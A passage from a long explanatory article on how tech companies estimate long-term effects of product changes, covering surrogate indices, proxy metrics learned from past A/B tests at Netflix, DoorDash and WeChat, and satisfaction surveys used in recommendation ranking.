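The control group follows the same rule with 0.98 in place of 0.976. Applying each rule 26 times gives 80.7% active with the change and 83.3% without it, so the estimated loss is 2.6 points, which is correct. The company does not need an older sample, and the surrogates do not have to capture the whole effect of the change.

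In a real application the state could combine many measures of a user's behaviour. Tran and colleagues also predict a weighted average of all future outcomes instead of the outcome on one date. They calculate it from the value of each state:

value of a state = expected outcome this period + γ × expected value of the next state

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later periods count for less. The long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average starting values, multiplied by 1 − γ.

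This approach replaces surrogacy with two other assumptions. The current state must contain everything about a user's past that matters for what happens next (the Markov property), and the change's effect on movements between states must not drift over time (stationarity). *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that efficient methods of this kind are available when the company observes every state through which long-term effects pass. If people grow steadily more tired of the ads while remaining active, a two-state model misses this, and a lapse rate estimated from the first two weeks is too low. Small errors also accumulate. If the company estimated the new lapse rate at 2.3% instead of 2.4%, it would predict a loss of 2.0 points instead of 2.6.

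Tran and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. The test shows that the method works when users behave roughly as the model assumes, but it doesn't show whether real users behave that way.

#### Longitudinal surrogates at WeChat

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, published in *Management Science*, takes a similar approach and tests it on two real experiments at the Chinese messaging platform WeChat. It links several short-term predictions into a long-term one. A model called the pivot index, with separate versions for the treatment and control groups, uses a user's surrogates in one period to predict those in the next. The company feeds these predictions back into the model to predict the following period, and so on. A longitudinal surrogate index then predicts the outcome from the last set of surrogates.

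The method requires that earlier exposure to the change affect later outcomes only through the surrogates at each link. The relationship between one period and the next must also stay the same, although the levels of the metrics can differ.

Both experiments tested ways to increase the number of days a week that people used WeChat's search function. One added shortcuts to recently opened apps and ran for seven weeks with 1.3 million users. The other showed trending topics in the search box and ran for 20 weeks with 3.6 million users. The effect of the trending topics did not clearly decline for seven weeks but then fell steadily, so WeChat did not launch the feature.

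The researchers hid the later weeks and predicted them from the earlier ones. As a baseline, they assumed that the average effect so far would continue. The table shows selected results, and lower figures are better. Mean squared error counts both bias and random noise.

| Experiment | Weeks used | Bias: linked predictions | Bias: baseline | Squared error: linked predictions | Squared error: baseline |
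|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App shortcuts | 2 | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| App shortcuts | 4 | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Trending topics | 8 | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.106 |
| Trending topics | 10 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.096 |

The linked predictions had much less bias, and they captured the decline in the trending-topics test, which the baseline could not do. But they were much noisier, because an error in one link carries over to the next. According to the paper, the method reduced bias by 59.8% on average without increasing mean squared error. However, its squared error was higher than this simple baseline's in five of the six cases in the paper. The method is therefore more useful for spotting that an effect will fade than for predicting its exact size in a given week.

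These were the only long experiments on a single change at WeChat Search during the study period, so the paper's evidence is limited to two tests of one product. Companies that have completed many long experiments can instead predict a change's long-term effect directly from how the effects of similar past changes developed. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses this method at the delivery company DoorDash.

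### Why the intervals can be too narrow

A company has to estimate the weights in its index from a limited number of users, but the usual standard error treats the weights as exact. For an index with one surrogate and a separate older sample, a better approximation is:

variance of the prediction = weight² × variance of the effect on the surrogate + (effect on the surrogate)² × variance of the weight

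In the sessions example, the usual calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.25 points. If the value of a session is estimated at 2 points with a standard error of 0.5, the full calculation gives 0.09 to 0.31 points, more than twice as wide. According to Chen, work on surrogate indices usually reports the narrower interval.

Even the wider interval assumes surrogacy. When the notifications annoyed users and the true effect was −0.3 points, both intervals were entirely above zero. A larger test would have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. Much of the index's precision comes from assuming surrogacy. In the Riverside data, Athey and colleagues calculate that the assumption cuts the standard error by two-thirds.

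Chen measured the consequences in Hillstrom, a public dataset from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the effect they were meant to estimate only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic test for the problem detected it in 11% of the random splits of the data.

The diagnostic compares the index with an estimate that also uses long-term outcomes, which Chen assumes are known for some users. In simulations with 10,000 users, a fifth of whom had known outcomes, the intervals became unreliable once about 9% of the effect bypassed the surrogate, but the diagnostic usually missed the problem until that share reached about 37%. With 100,000 users, the diagnostic could detect smaller violations, usually missing them only below about 16%, but the intervals also became unreliable sooner, at about 3%.

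When some long-term outcomes are available, Chen recommends a method called PPI++ (from "prediction-powered inference") that uses them to correct the index:

estimate = actual effect among users with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among users with known outcomes)

The weight λ depends on how well the predictions match the known outcomes. In the notifications example, the predicted effect is 0.2 points in both sets of users, apart from chance differences, so the term in brackets is zero and the estimate is the actual effect of −0.3 points. The method removes the bias as long as the users with known outcomes are a random sample of everyone in the test.

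Correcting the index loses most of its precision. If 20,000 of the 100,000 users in each group have known outcomes, an estimate of the effect from their retention alone has a standard error of about 0.5 points. In Chen's simulations with good surrogates, PPI++ reduced the typical error by roughly a quarter to a third at best. Even with that reduction, the company could not tell a 0.3-point loss from a gain. For six-month retention, it would also have no known outcomes until the first users had been in the test for six months.

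## Testing surrogates against past experiments, and learning them from those experiments

A company can check a surrogate index by applying it to old tests that ran long enough to measure the long-term outcomes, rather than waiting for those outcomes in a new test. If it has many such tests, it can also use them, instead of ordinary usage data, to choose the surrogates and their weights.

### Netflix's 200 tests

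Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked an index on 200 of Netflix's A/B tests of personalisation algorithms. The tests had 1,098 arms between them, an arm being one new version that Netflix compared with a control group. The long-term outcome was a daily metric averaged over 63 days. The researchers predicted it from the first 14 days of the same metric, which makes their index an auto-surrogate, a short-run version of the long-term metric itself:

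predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁ × day 1 + β₂ × day 2 + … + β₁₄ × day 14

They estimated the weights from the same users' behaviour in the 63 days before the test, and separately from another test in the same part of the product. The two versions gave similar results.

If Netflix launches every arm that shows a statistically significant gain, the index and the 63-day measurement lead to the same decision about 95% of the time. Of the arms that would be launched based on the index, 79% also qualify on the 63-day result (precision). The index identifies 65% of all the arms that qualify on the 63-day result (recall).

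These figures are consistent only if few arms win on the 63-day result. Let w be the share of arms that do. Decisions based on the index miss winners equal to 0.35w of all arms and launch another 0.65w/0.79 − 0.65w = 0.17w that did not win. The total disagreement is 0.52w, which equals 5% when w is 9.6%. The table shows the approximate counts this implies.

| | Index says launch | Index says don't launch | Total |
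|---|---|---|---|
| Significant gain at 63 days | 68 | 37 | 105 |
| No significant gain at 63 days | 18 | 975 | 993 |
| Total | 86 | 1,012 | 1,098 |

A rule that never launched anything would agree with the 63-day result 90% of the time, so the index's 95% agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy. Its errors are more informative. The index misses 37 of 105 winners, and 18 of its 86 launches lack a significant gain at 63 days.

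Other figures in the paper support this reading. About 21% of arms had a significant effect in either direction at 63 days, but only 13.5% did on the index. If "better", "worse" and "no significant difference" count as separate verdicts, the two methods can agree on at most 92.5% of arms, so the 95% must refer to launch decisions. Excluding the winners, about 126 arms had a significant loss at 63 days and about 62 had one on the index, so the index detected at most about half of the harmful arms.

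This does little damage at a company that launches only significant improvements. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the 86 arms the index would have launched was significantly harmful at 63 days, though with a sample that size the true failure rate could still be about 3%, or higher if arms from the same test tend to fail together. But a team that used the index as a guardrail, and blocked only significant harm, would have let through at least half of the harmful arms.

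The index's estimates varied less than the direct ones, so one would expect more of them to be significant. Fewer were, which Zhang and colleagues call surprising. This could happen if the index understated both gains and losses. The near-zero average error is consistent with this explanation, because the two kinds of error cancel.

The 63-day result can also be wrong about a change's effect. Some of the 105 winners are probably false positives, and rejecting them would be correct. Chance can also make the index look better than it is, because both measurements come from the same users and the first 14 days count towards the 63-day average. If an arm happens to contain unusually keen viewers, both the index and the 63-day result will show a gain.

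Zhang and colleagues argue that the index is worth using despite the missed winners. Running tests for two weeks instead of two months would let Netflix run up to four times as many, and at 65% recall it would need only about 1.5 times as many to find the same number of winners. This assumes that Netflix has enough good ideas to fill the extra tests, that their effects are similar and add up, and that the missed winners are interchangeable with the ones found. If the index mostly misses changes whose benefits grow slowly, the extra two-week tests will miss changes of that kind too.

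Netflix's study covers one kind of change over two months. Facebook's reduction in notifications lowered use at first and raised it after a year, so it could have looked bad at both 14 and 63 days. In a study like Netflix's, those two results would count as agreement.

### Nine trials that lasted for years

Development economists have followed people for much longer. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) applied surrogate indices to nine randomised trials with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. The trials tested cash transfers, deworming, psychotherapy and other programmes in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. They used the same method as the job-training test, taking the surrogates from earlier surveys.

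Bernard and colleagues found that the index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. This happened with every prediction method they tried, from a regression on one surrogate to machine learning. They suspect that the surveys did not measure some of the ways the programmes worked, and that the prediction models were biased. A model's accuracy in predicting individual outcomes did not appear to affect the bias. This is awkward for a company, because predictive accuracy is the easiest thing to check when building an index.

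The index's standard errors were on average 52% as large as those of the direct estimates, so it can still be the better choice in a small trial. If s is the standard error of the direct estimate, the typical errors are:

- direct estimate: s
- index: √(0.05² + (0.52 × s)²)

The index has the smaller error when s is above about 0.06 standard deviations, as in a trial with fewer than roughly 1,200 people split into two equal groups. On a platform with 100,000 users per group, the direct estimate has a standard error of only 0.0045. Effects on platforms are usually much smaller than those of a cash grant, so the index's bias is probably smaller too. But even a bias of 0.005, a tenth of the bias in these trials, would make the index less accurate than waiting for the real outcome.

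Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the surrogate index as a reasonable lower bound on the long-term effect. This works for beneficial programmes if the index always underestimates their effects, but an average over nine trials does not prove that it does. If the index also understates losses, the rule would be dangerous for harmful changes.

### What users' own choices can't reveal

An index built from ordinary usage data depends on comparing people who chose to behave differently. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, tested how well such comparisons work at Twitter. They did not test surrogate indices, but those face the same problem of confounding.

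The researchers used four experiments, each with millions of users, on features that people could turn off: recommended push notifications, recommended emails, the ranked timeline and a filter for low-quality notifications. The control group didn't get the feature. In the treatment group it was on by default, and between 1% and 10% of users turned it off. The researchers could therefore measure each feature's true effect on the users who kept it, then try to recover that effect by comparing those users with the ones who opted out.

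For the notifications, emails and timeline, the comparison had the wrong sign. The randomised experiments showed that these features increased use, but people who turned them off spent more time on Twitter, which suggested the opposite. For the quality filter, the comparison had the right sign but overstated the reduction in blocked accounts by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

The estimates still had the wrong signs after the researchers tried matching similar users, regression and reweighting, using up to twelve characteristics such as account age and number of followers. Reweighting made the two groups similar on almost all of these characteristics, so they would have passed the standard check for a fair comparison. People who opt out may be heavy users who take the trouble to change settings, or they may turn off exactly the features that suit them badly, and account characteristics don't capture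 either possibility.

Pandora's estimates from usage data failed in a similar way. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe therefore preferred to learn surrogates from experiments where possible. However, two companies reported that indices built from usage data led to much the same launch decisions as the long-term outcomes.

### Using each experiment as one observation

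To learn from past experiments, a company treats each one as a data point. It records the change's effect on a proxy, such as weekly sessions, and on the long-term outcome, such as retention, then fits a line through the points. If changes that raised sessions more also raised retention more, the slope gives the expected gain in retention per extra session. Because each experiment assigned users at random, differences in enthusiasm between light and heavy users should no longer confound the relationship.

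The DoorDash method of Hartog and colleagues takes this approach, using a dataset of 196 experiments to predict a change's effect on day 55 from its effects on days 6 to 19. It selects the past experiments whose early effects followed the path most similar to the new test's, usually about a quarter of them, then fits a regression to those and applies it to the new test. The researchers trained it on the oldest 50 to 140 experiments and predicted the next 50, as a company would have to in practice. Its errors were substantially smaller than those of methods that predict each group's average outcome and subtract.

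An ordinary surrogate index might fail at DoorDash because a linear index assumes that the same weights apply to treatment effects and outcomes. In the data, the two developed differently over time (p = 0.00002). Hartog and colleagues had only daily averages for each group, so they couldn't compare their method with an index built from individual users' data. Their theory also assumes that each experiment is large enough for random differences between users to be negligible. In smaller experiments, those differences can make a relationship appear where none exists.

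### How shared noise imitates a relationship

Suppose that among ordinary users, each extra weekly session goes with 2 points more retention because enthusiasts visit more often and are more likely to stay. A company has run hundreds of experiments that changed sessions a little but had no effect on retention. In some, chance put a few more enthusiasts in the treatment group, so the estimated effects on sessions and retention are both positive. In others, the control group got more enthusiasts, and both estimates are negative. When the company plots the retention estimates against the session estimates, the points slope upwards.

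The fitted slope is:

slope = (covariance of true effects + covariance of noise) / (variance of true effects on the proxy + variance of noise in the proxy)

With 100,000 users per group and a standard deviation of three sessions, the noise in the effect on sessions has a standard deviation of 0.013. If the true effects on sessions have the same standard deviation, noise makes up half of the denominator and the slope is 2 × 0.5 = 1 point of retention per session, when the correct slope is zero. Adding more experiments of the same size only makes the company more certain of the wrong slope. With four times as many users in each experiment, the slope falls to 0.4 points.

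A company can expose the problem with placebo experiments. It takes each old test and randomly reshuffles the users' group labels. The shuffled groups differ only by chance, so every true effect is zero. Sigerson and colleagues note that the estimated effects on different metrics will still be strongly related. In the example, the placebo slope is 2 points per session, steeper than the slope in the real tests. If a company's real plot looks much like its placebo plot, the company has learned little from its experiments beyond what it could see in ordinary usage data.

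Shared noise can also make a method look more accurate than it is. The DoorDash researchers compared their predictions with the effects measured on day 55, which come from the same users as the early effects. A method can therefore score well partly by predicting which groups happened to contain better customers. How much this matters depends on the size of the experiments.

### Removing the noise

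One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into halves A and B, and compare the effect on sessions in A with the effect on retention in B. Both halves got the same change, but a surplus of enthusiasts in A doesn't make one in B more likely. In the example, the covariance between the two measured effects is then zero on average, as it should be.

If the true slope is 1 instead of zero, a simple regression across the halves gives only about a third of it, because noise in half A still inflates the denominator. The company can correct this by using the two halves in the denominator as well:

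slope = covariance(sessions in A, retention in B) / covariance(sessions in A, sessions in B)

Another remedy is to keep all the users together, estimate from individual data how much sessions and retention vary together by chance, and subtract that amount from the covariance of the estimated effects. Bibaut and colleagues (2024) developed estimators of this kind at Netflix, which used them to build a new proxy from several metrics. Subtraction becomes unreliable when the experiments' real effects are small relative to the noise. If real effects account for only 5% of the variation, a 5% error in the noise estimate is almost as large as the variation they cause.

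Companies can also run larger experiments, drop noisy metrics or learn only from the experiments with the largest effects. Dropping a metric causes bias if much of the effect passes through it, and the relationship among very large effects may not hold for ordinary ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that Day and colleagues (2026) at Meta use experiments as "instruments", meaning that their model of long-term changes relies on differences that random assignment created. The model also limits its weights to avoid fitting noise.

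### Judging a rule by what it would have earned

A company doesn't need the correct slope if it only wants a good rule for launching changes. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* examines how much a rule would have added to the north-star metric if Netflix had used it in past tests. The obvious calculation applies the rule to each test and adds up the measured gains of the arms it picks. This calculation suffers from the winner's curse, and shared noise makes the problem worse. A rule based on clicks picks groups that happen to contain keen users, and those groups also have higher measured retention, so a clickbait metric can look like an excellent proxy.

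Cross-validation separates the choice from the measurement:

1. Split the users in each past test at random into, say, ten parts.
2. Apply the rule to nine parts and see which arm it picks.
3. Measure that arm's effect on the north star in the tenth part.
4. Repeat with each part left out, and average over all parts and tests.

The resulting estimate is slightly low because the rule uses only nine tenths of the data, but luck in those nine parts cannot inflate the gain measured in the tenth. In simulations with small experiments, the obvious calculation ranked a bad proxy above a good one, while cross-validation ranked them correctly.

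Netflix applied this to 123 tests of product changes such as improved recommendations. It compared its existing proxy with the new one and with a rule that accepted a significant gain in either. That rule would have increased the total gain in the north star by an estimated 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Netflix adopted it because the possible gain was large and the change had little downside. The researchers also tried other rules that they do not report, so the winner's curse may apply to the choice of rule as well.

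Cross-validation also cannot detect effects that appear after the old tests ended. If those tests recorded retention for two months, a rule that harms retention in the sixth month can still rank first.

### Sensitive proxies and well-aligned ones

A useful proxy has to be sensitive enough to show a measurable response to changes, and aligned enough to move in the same direction as the north star metric. Zito and colleagues found that these qualities conflict. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, they look for combinations of metrics that cannot become more sensitive without becoming less aligned. The company then has to choose from a range of candidates.

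Tripuraneni and colleagues (2024), whose work also comes from Google, found that the best choice depends on the size of the experiment. The reason is easiest to see for a company that launches every change with a positive estimated effect on the proxy. If true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the expected gain in the north star is proportional to:

score = correlation between true effects on proxy and north star × √(share of variation in measured proxy effects that is real)

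Suppose clicks have a correlation of 0.5 with the north star metric and are measured with almost no noise. Minutes watched have a correlation of 0.9, but with 100,000 users per group, only 20% of the variation in their measured effects is real. With four times as many users, that share rises to 50%.

| Proxy | Score with 100,000 users per group | Score with 400,000 users per group |
|---|---|---|
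| Clicks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minutes watched | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The company should use clicks in the small experiment and minutes watched in the large one. Chou avoids a sudden switch by blending the proxy with the north star, for cases where the test records both:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star

The best weights are approximately proportional to (Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ × Γ. Here Σ describes how true effects vary across experiments, Ω describes the noise between users, n is the number of users per group and z is the significance threshold. Γ measures how closely each metric's true effect follows the north star's. As n grows, the noise term approaches zero and all the weight shifts toward the north star.

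Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, using plays as the north star and clicks as the proxy. About 60% of arms significantly affected clicks, but only 25% significantly affected plays. For experiments with fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best blend was clicks alone. At 5 million it gave clicks 52% of the weight, and at 25 million about 10%. The blend had higher expected returns than either metric at every size, though this follows from choosing the weights to maximise those returns under the model. Chou did not test the blend on new experiments. The tests were so large that shared noise hardly mattered, and splitting the users into halves left the slope almost unchanged.

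Simulations in the same paper show that larger tests can make relying on a proxy riskier. With Chou's settings and a correlation of 0.8 between the true effects on the proxy and the north star, a rule that launches any significant gain in the proxy would often accept changes that have no effect on the north star. It would accept about 28% of them with 1,000 users per group and about 45% with 20,000, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%. The rate rises because a larger test is better at detecting a real gain in clicks, including one that brings no extra plays.

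Plays are also a short-term outcome, so combining them with clicks helps with weak signals but does not capture effects that appear after the test.

### When teams aim at the surrogate

Goodhart's law applies even to a surrogate that a company has learned correctly. A participant in the workshop gave the example of a company whose past experiments show that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60. A team then sends a notification every 7 days to bring people back when the company measures engagement.

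Suppose that in past experiments, each extra percentage point of activity on day 7 led to 0.6 points on day 60. The team's notification raises day-7 activity by 3 points, so the surrogate predicts a gain of 1.8 points, or 180,000 more active users on a service with 10 million. But the notification doesn't make the product more useful, so people who open the app only to clear an alert have no new reason to use it on day 60. If the alerts annoy some of them, the long-term effect may be negative. Splitting experiments and subtracting noise would not have prevented this error, because the relationship was real for the earlier changes, which raised day-7 activity by making the product more useful.

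This can happen without anyone cheating, as with Bing's query count. A team that keeps the best-scoring of 50 notifications may choose the day-7 version without knowing why it works. One check is to look at activity on days 6 and 8, which a better product should also raise, whereas a well-timed alert produces a spike on day 7. Such checks are easier with a simple surrogate. Many workshop participants distrusted complicated indices because they could not explain to decision-makers why the score had moved.

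Participants also generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the kind of change the company learned it from. A surrogate built from notification tests could be very misleading for a ranking change, or even for new notifications if teams now design them differently. Matching a new test to similar old ones, as the DoorDash method does, helps if the changes work in the same way, but the effects of two changes can follow the same path for 20 days for quite different reasons.

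### Too few long experiments to check with

A company can only find out whether a surrogate still works by running some new experiments for a long time, and most companies have few long experiments. To learn a surrogate's weights from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as the surrogate has components, and usually far more. Checking an existing surrogate takes fewer, but a handful still leaves much uncertainty. If a surrogate predicts the right direction in all ten of a company's long experiments, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%. Holdouts add some evidence, but a holdout that combines many launches cannot show which prediction was wrong.

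The long tests also have to be large. The diagnostic Chen proposed detected the failure of a surrogate index on a public dataset of nearly 14 million users from the advertising company Criteo. On smaller samples of the same data, it no longer detected the failure, even though the index was still unreliable.

Companies tend to stop obviously harmful tests early, so they also have to assume that a surrogate that detects gains will detect losses equally well. Netflix's results cast some doubt on this, since its index detected 65% of the arms with a significant gain at 63 days but at most about half of those with a significant loss.

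## Satisfaction surveys

A surrogate index predicts whatever long-term outcome the company chose, usually some form of continued use. But people can keep opening an app out of habit while wishing they spent less time on it, so platforms also ask users what they think of the app.

In an item-level survey, platforms ask users about one piece of content, such as whether a video was worth their time. They use the answers to train a model that estimates how each user would rate other content, then use its estimates in ranking. In a user-level survey, platforms ask about the product as a whole, or about the user's overall experience or well-being. They compare the average answers between the two groups in an A/B test, or between a holdout group and everyone else.

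### From one answer to a ranking

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey about individual videos in Facebook's short-video feed. Every day Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matched their interests. A small share of users accounts for most likes and comments, but a random survey can also reach people who rarely react. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a similar system at Meta that surveys people regardless of whether they watched, liked or skipped the video, so the sample includes bad recommendations.

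Thousands of answers a day cover only a tiny part of what people watch. To predict the rest, a platform:

1. weights the answers, so that people who rarely respond are not underrepresented;
2. turns the five-point scale into yes or no (Bakhshi and colleagues count 4 and 5 as yes and 1 and 2 as no, and leave out 3 because including it made the model less accurate);
3. trains a model to predict that yes or no from data it has for every video, such as the main system's estimate of whether the user will like or share it;
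4. checks the predictions against answers the model has not seen, which YouTube holds back for this purpose.

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between predicted and actual survey answers is typically about 0.2. The predictions therefore explain only 4% (0.2²) of the variation in answers, far too little to know what a particular person thinks of a particular video. They can still improve a ranking, because the platform chooses from many candidates. If predictions and answers follow normal distributions, the 10% of videos with the highest predictions would have a mean rating 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean, and about 64% of them would be rated above average, compared with 50% of videos chosen at random.

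Engagement may be a worse guide to what interests people than a model trained on survey answers. When Meta used rules based on engagement, only 48.3% of the videos they picked as interesting matched what people said in the survey. The model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%, which still left more than a third of its picks not matching.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the formula that TikTok uses to add the predictions to its ranking:

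final score = other scores + sum of (weight × predicted probability of each survey answer)

Suppose video A scores 0.50 on predicted likes, shares and follows, and video B scores 0.47. The model predicts a 30% chance that the viewer would answer "I don't like it" in a survey about A, and a 10% chance for B. If that answer has a weight of −0.2, A's total is 0.44 and B's is 0.45, so B ranks higher. The weight determines how much predicted engagement the platform gives up for a better predicted survey answer.

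Bakhshi and colleagues change a video's score only when the prediction is fairly confident. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the adjustment is:

- a fixed boost if p is above 0.76;
- a penalty proportional to 0.38 − p if p is below 0.38;
- nothing in between.

They set the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would get a positive answer. The target accuracy for demotions was only 60%, so about four in ten demotions are mistakes.

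YouTube uses a measure it calls valued watchtime, which counts only the minutes people spend on videos they rate four or five stars. A 6-minute video with an 80% chance of such a rating scores higher than a 10-minute video with a 40% chance, at 4.8 expected minutes against 4.

### Results from survey-based ranking

The table shows published results from A/B tests and launches.

| Survey answers predicted | Result |
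|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020: "worth your time", for political content | 12% fewer views of misinformation in a 15-day test |
| TikTok: dislike and "inappropriate" | 1.75% fewer reports, 2.57% fewer dislikes |
| Facebook Reels: match with interests | 5.4% more high survey ratings, 6.84% fewer low ones |
| Meta video feed: likely to return for similar posts | 0.03% more sessions per user, 1.36% less reported content in 14 days |

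In the "worth your time" result, people saw less misinformation even though the question does not mention accuracy. The figure comes from an internal Facebook document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. It does not show that people became better informed or more satisfied.

Meta trained its Reels model to predict high survey ratings, then reported that the same kind of rating went up. Goodhart's law applies here too, because a platform that ranks by predicted answers can no longer use those answers as an independent check. Changes in retention or in the number of posts people report are better evidence, since the model was not trained on them directly.

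In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that item-level surveys improve retention, although several platforms said that predicted survey answers correlated with retention. Later evidence suggests very small gains. The 0.03% gain in sessions has a 95% interval of 0.004% to 0.056% and comes from a test that lasted only two weeks. Yu and colleagues report that an improved version of TikTok's model raised long-term retention by 0.01%, but they give no margin of error.

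### How many answers a comparison needs

For a user-level survey, with an effect of d standard deviations, the usual sample-size formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations with 80% power requires about 39,000 answers per group. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, that effect would move the average from 4.00 to 4.02, as if one user in 50 gave a rating one point higher. If 2% of people respond, the company has to ask about two million people in each group.

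| Effect (standard deviations) | Answers per group | People asked per group at a 2% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 78,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 310,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 2.0 million |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

A service with 10 million users could not detect the smallest of these effects even if it surveyed everyone. It can measure much smaller effects on visits because it records every user's visits automatically.

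Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Two platforms in their workshop used satisfaction surveys to evaluate launches or long-term progress, but participants agreed that most ranking changes had effects too small for the surveys to detect. Narrower questions work better. For example, one platform found that it could reduce teenagers' reports of unwanted contact from strangers, but that raising their general well-being was quite difficult.

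### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021). Clicks and comments do not measure well-being, so a survey was a natural way to check whether the change improved it.

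Cunningham and colleagues collect the results from internal Facebook documents. The new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5% compared with users who did not get it. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the recent changes with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. Results on satisfaction with the feed, its relevance and whether it showed people who mattered to the user were not significant or barely significant.

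The satisfaction gain is small whether Facebook meant a relative rise of 0.5% or a rise of 0.5 percentage points. If 30% of users had given the top rating before, the relative rise would bring this to 30.15%, and detecting it would take about 1.5 million answers per group. A rise of 0.5 percentage points, to 30.5%, would take 130,000 per group.

The well-being result is more informative than most findings of "no effect" because the survey was large. With 50,000 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 standard deviations. With only 10,000 in the holdout, the effect would have to be 0.03 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Facebook can be fairly confident that the change did not produce a sizeable average gain in well-being among the people who answered, though improving well-being was part of the change's stated purpose. The survey could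 still have missed a small effect, or harm to some users that was offset by gains for others.

It also gave no warning about the kind of content that was spreading. About fourteen months after the change, Nieman Lab described a report by the tracking company NewsWhip in which divisive topics did well and "angry" reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab acknowledged that such content might have risen without the change.

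An internal document from 2020 concluded that sentiment metrics were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". The arithmetic supports this for a two-week test of one feature, but noise is a weaker reason to ignore the metrics in a large holdout, where the effects of many launches add up.

### When a survey finds no effect

Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts. Users reported 2% less negative social comparison (feeling worse about themselves after comparing themselves with others), but their general well-being did not measurably change.

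The test might have missed a real benefit. Suppose 20% of users compare themselves negatively with others, and hiding likes reduces that share by 2%, to 19.6%. The change then helps four users in every 1,000. Even if each gains half a standard deviation in well-being, the average rises by only 0.002 standard deviations. Detecting that would take almost four million answers per group.

A null result from a small survey is only weak evidence that a change is harmless. Suppose a company thinks a change is equally likely to lower satisfaction by 0.02 standard deviations or to have no effect. With 5,000 answers per group, the survey would have only a 17% chance of detecting the harm if it exists, so a null result would lower the probability of harm from 50% to just 47%. With 39,000 answers per group, a null result would lower it to 17%.

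The problem also arises in research on how platforms affect people's beliefs. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses an experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Removing content from untrustworthy sources did not measurably shift beliefs, but most users rarely saw such content, so the average effect would be small even if the content strongly influenced the few who saw a lot of it. The article warns that technology companies may use the study to clear themselves of blame.

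### Who answers

Suppose a video service such as TikTok surveys 50,000 enthusiasts, of whom 4% respond, and 50,000 casual users, of whom 1% respond. If 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of casual users like the videos they see, then 60% of all the users surveyed like them. But the survey gets 2,000 answers from enthusiasts and 500 from casual users, so 72% of the answers are positive.

TikTok corrects for this by estimating each person's chance of answering and weighting their answer by the inverse of that chance. In the example, an enthusiast's answer counts 25 times and a casual user's 100 times, which brings the average back to 60%. The weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few answers now account for much of the average. The 2,500 weighted answers are about as informative as 1,600 from a random sample.

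Even though both groups in an A/B test contain the same mix of people, this bias doesn't cancel out if the change affects who answers. Suppose a change halves the response rate among casual users but leaves everyone's opinion the same. The unweighted average in the treatment group rises from 72% to about 76%, so the change appears to make people happier. In one of TikTok's tests, the reduction in complaints about sexual content was 1.44% in the raw answers and 3.9% after weighting.

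Weights can only correct for differences that the company measures. If annoyed users close the survey while contented users of the same age, country and viewing history answer it, the weighted result will still be too favourable. Short experiments also tend to contain too many highly active users, as Sigerson and colleagues note. An item-level survey that samples videos at random makes this worse, because someone who watches 200 videos a day is 20 times as likely to get a question as someone who watches ten.

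Some people tap an answer at random to get back to their feed, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation of TikTok's surveys. If a fifth of respondents in both groups do this, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth, and the survey needs over 50% more answers to detect it.

### Wording and scales

Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found that people answered "Does this post make you angry?" very differently from a question about whether it would anger others. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so the answers do not separate a decent video from an excellent one. YouTube has used a scale on which four of the five options were favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

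Another way around the problem is to ask people to choose between posts. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes a survey in which people said whether they would rather see a viral story or another post. If most preferred the other post, Facebook could rank the viral story lower.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three wordings of a survey question in 18 countries, collecting about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They tested whether a person's answer about one video helped predict whether that person would watch videos again the next day. A model based on behaviour alone was right 78% of the time. Adding answers about how likely people were to come back to the platform for similar posts raised this to 83%. Adding answers about interests or "worth your time" made no significant difference.

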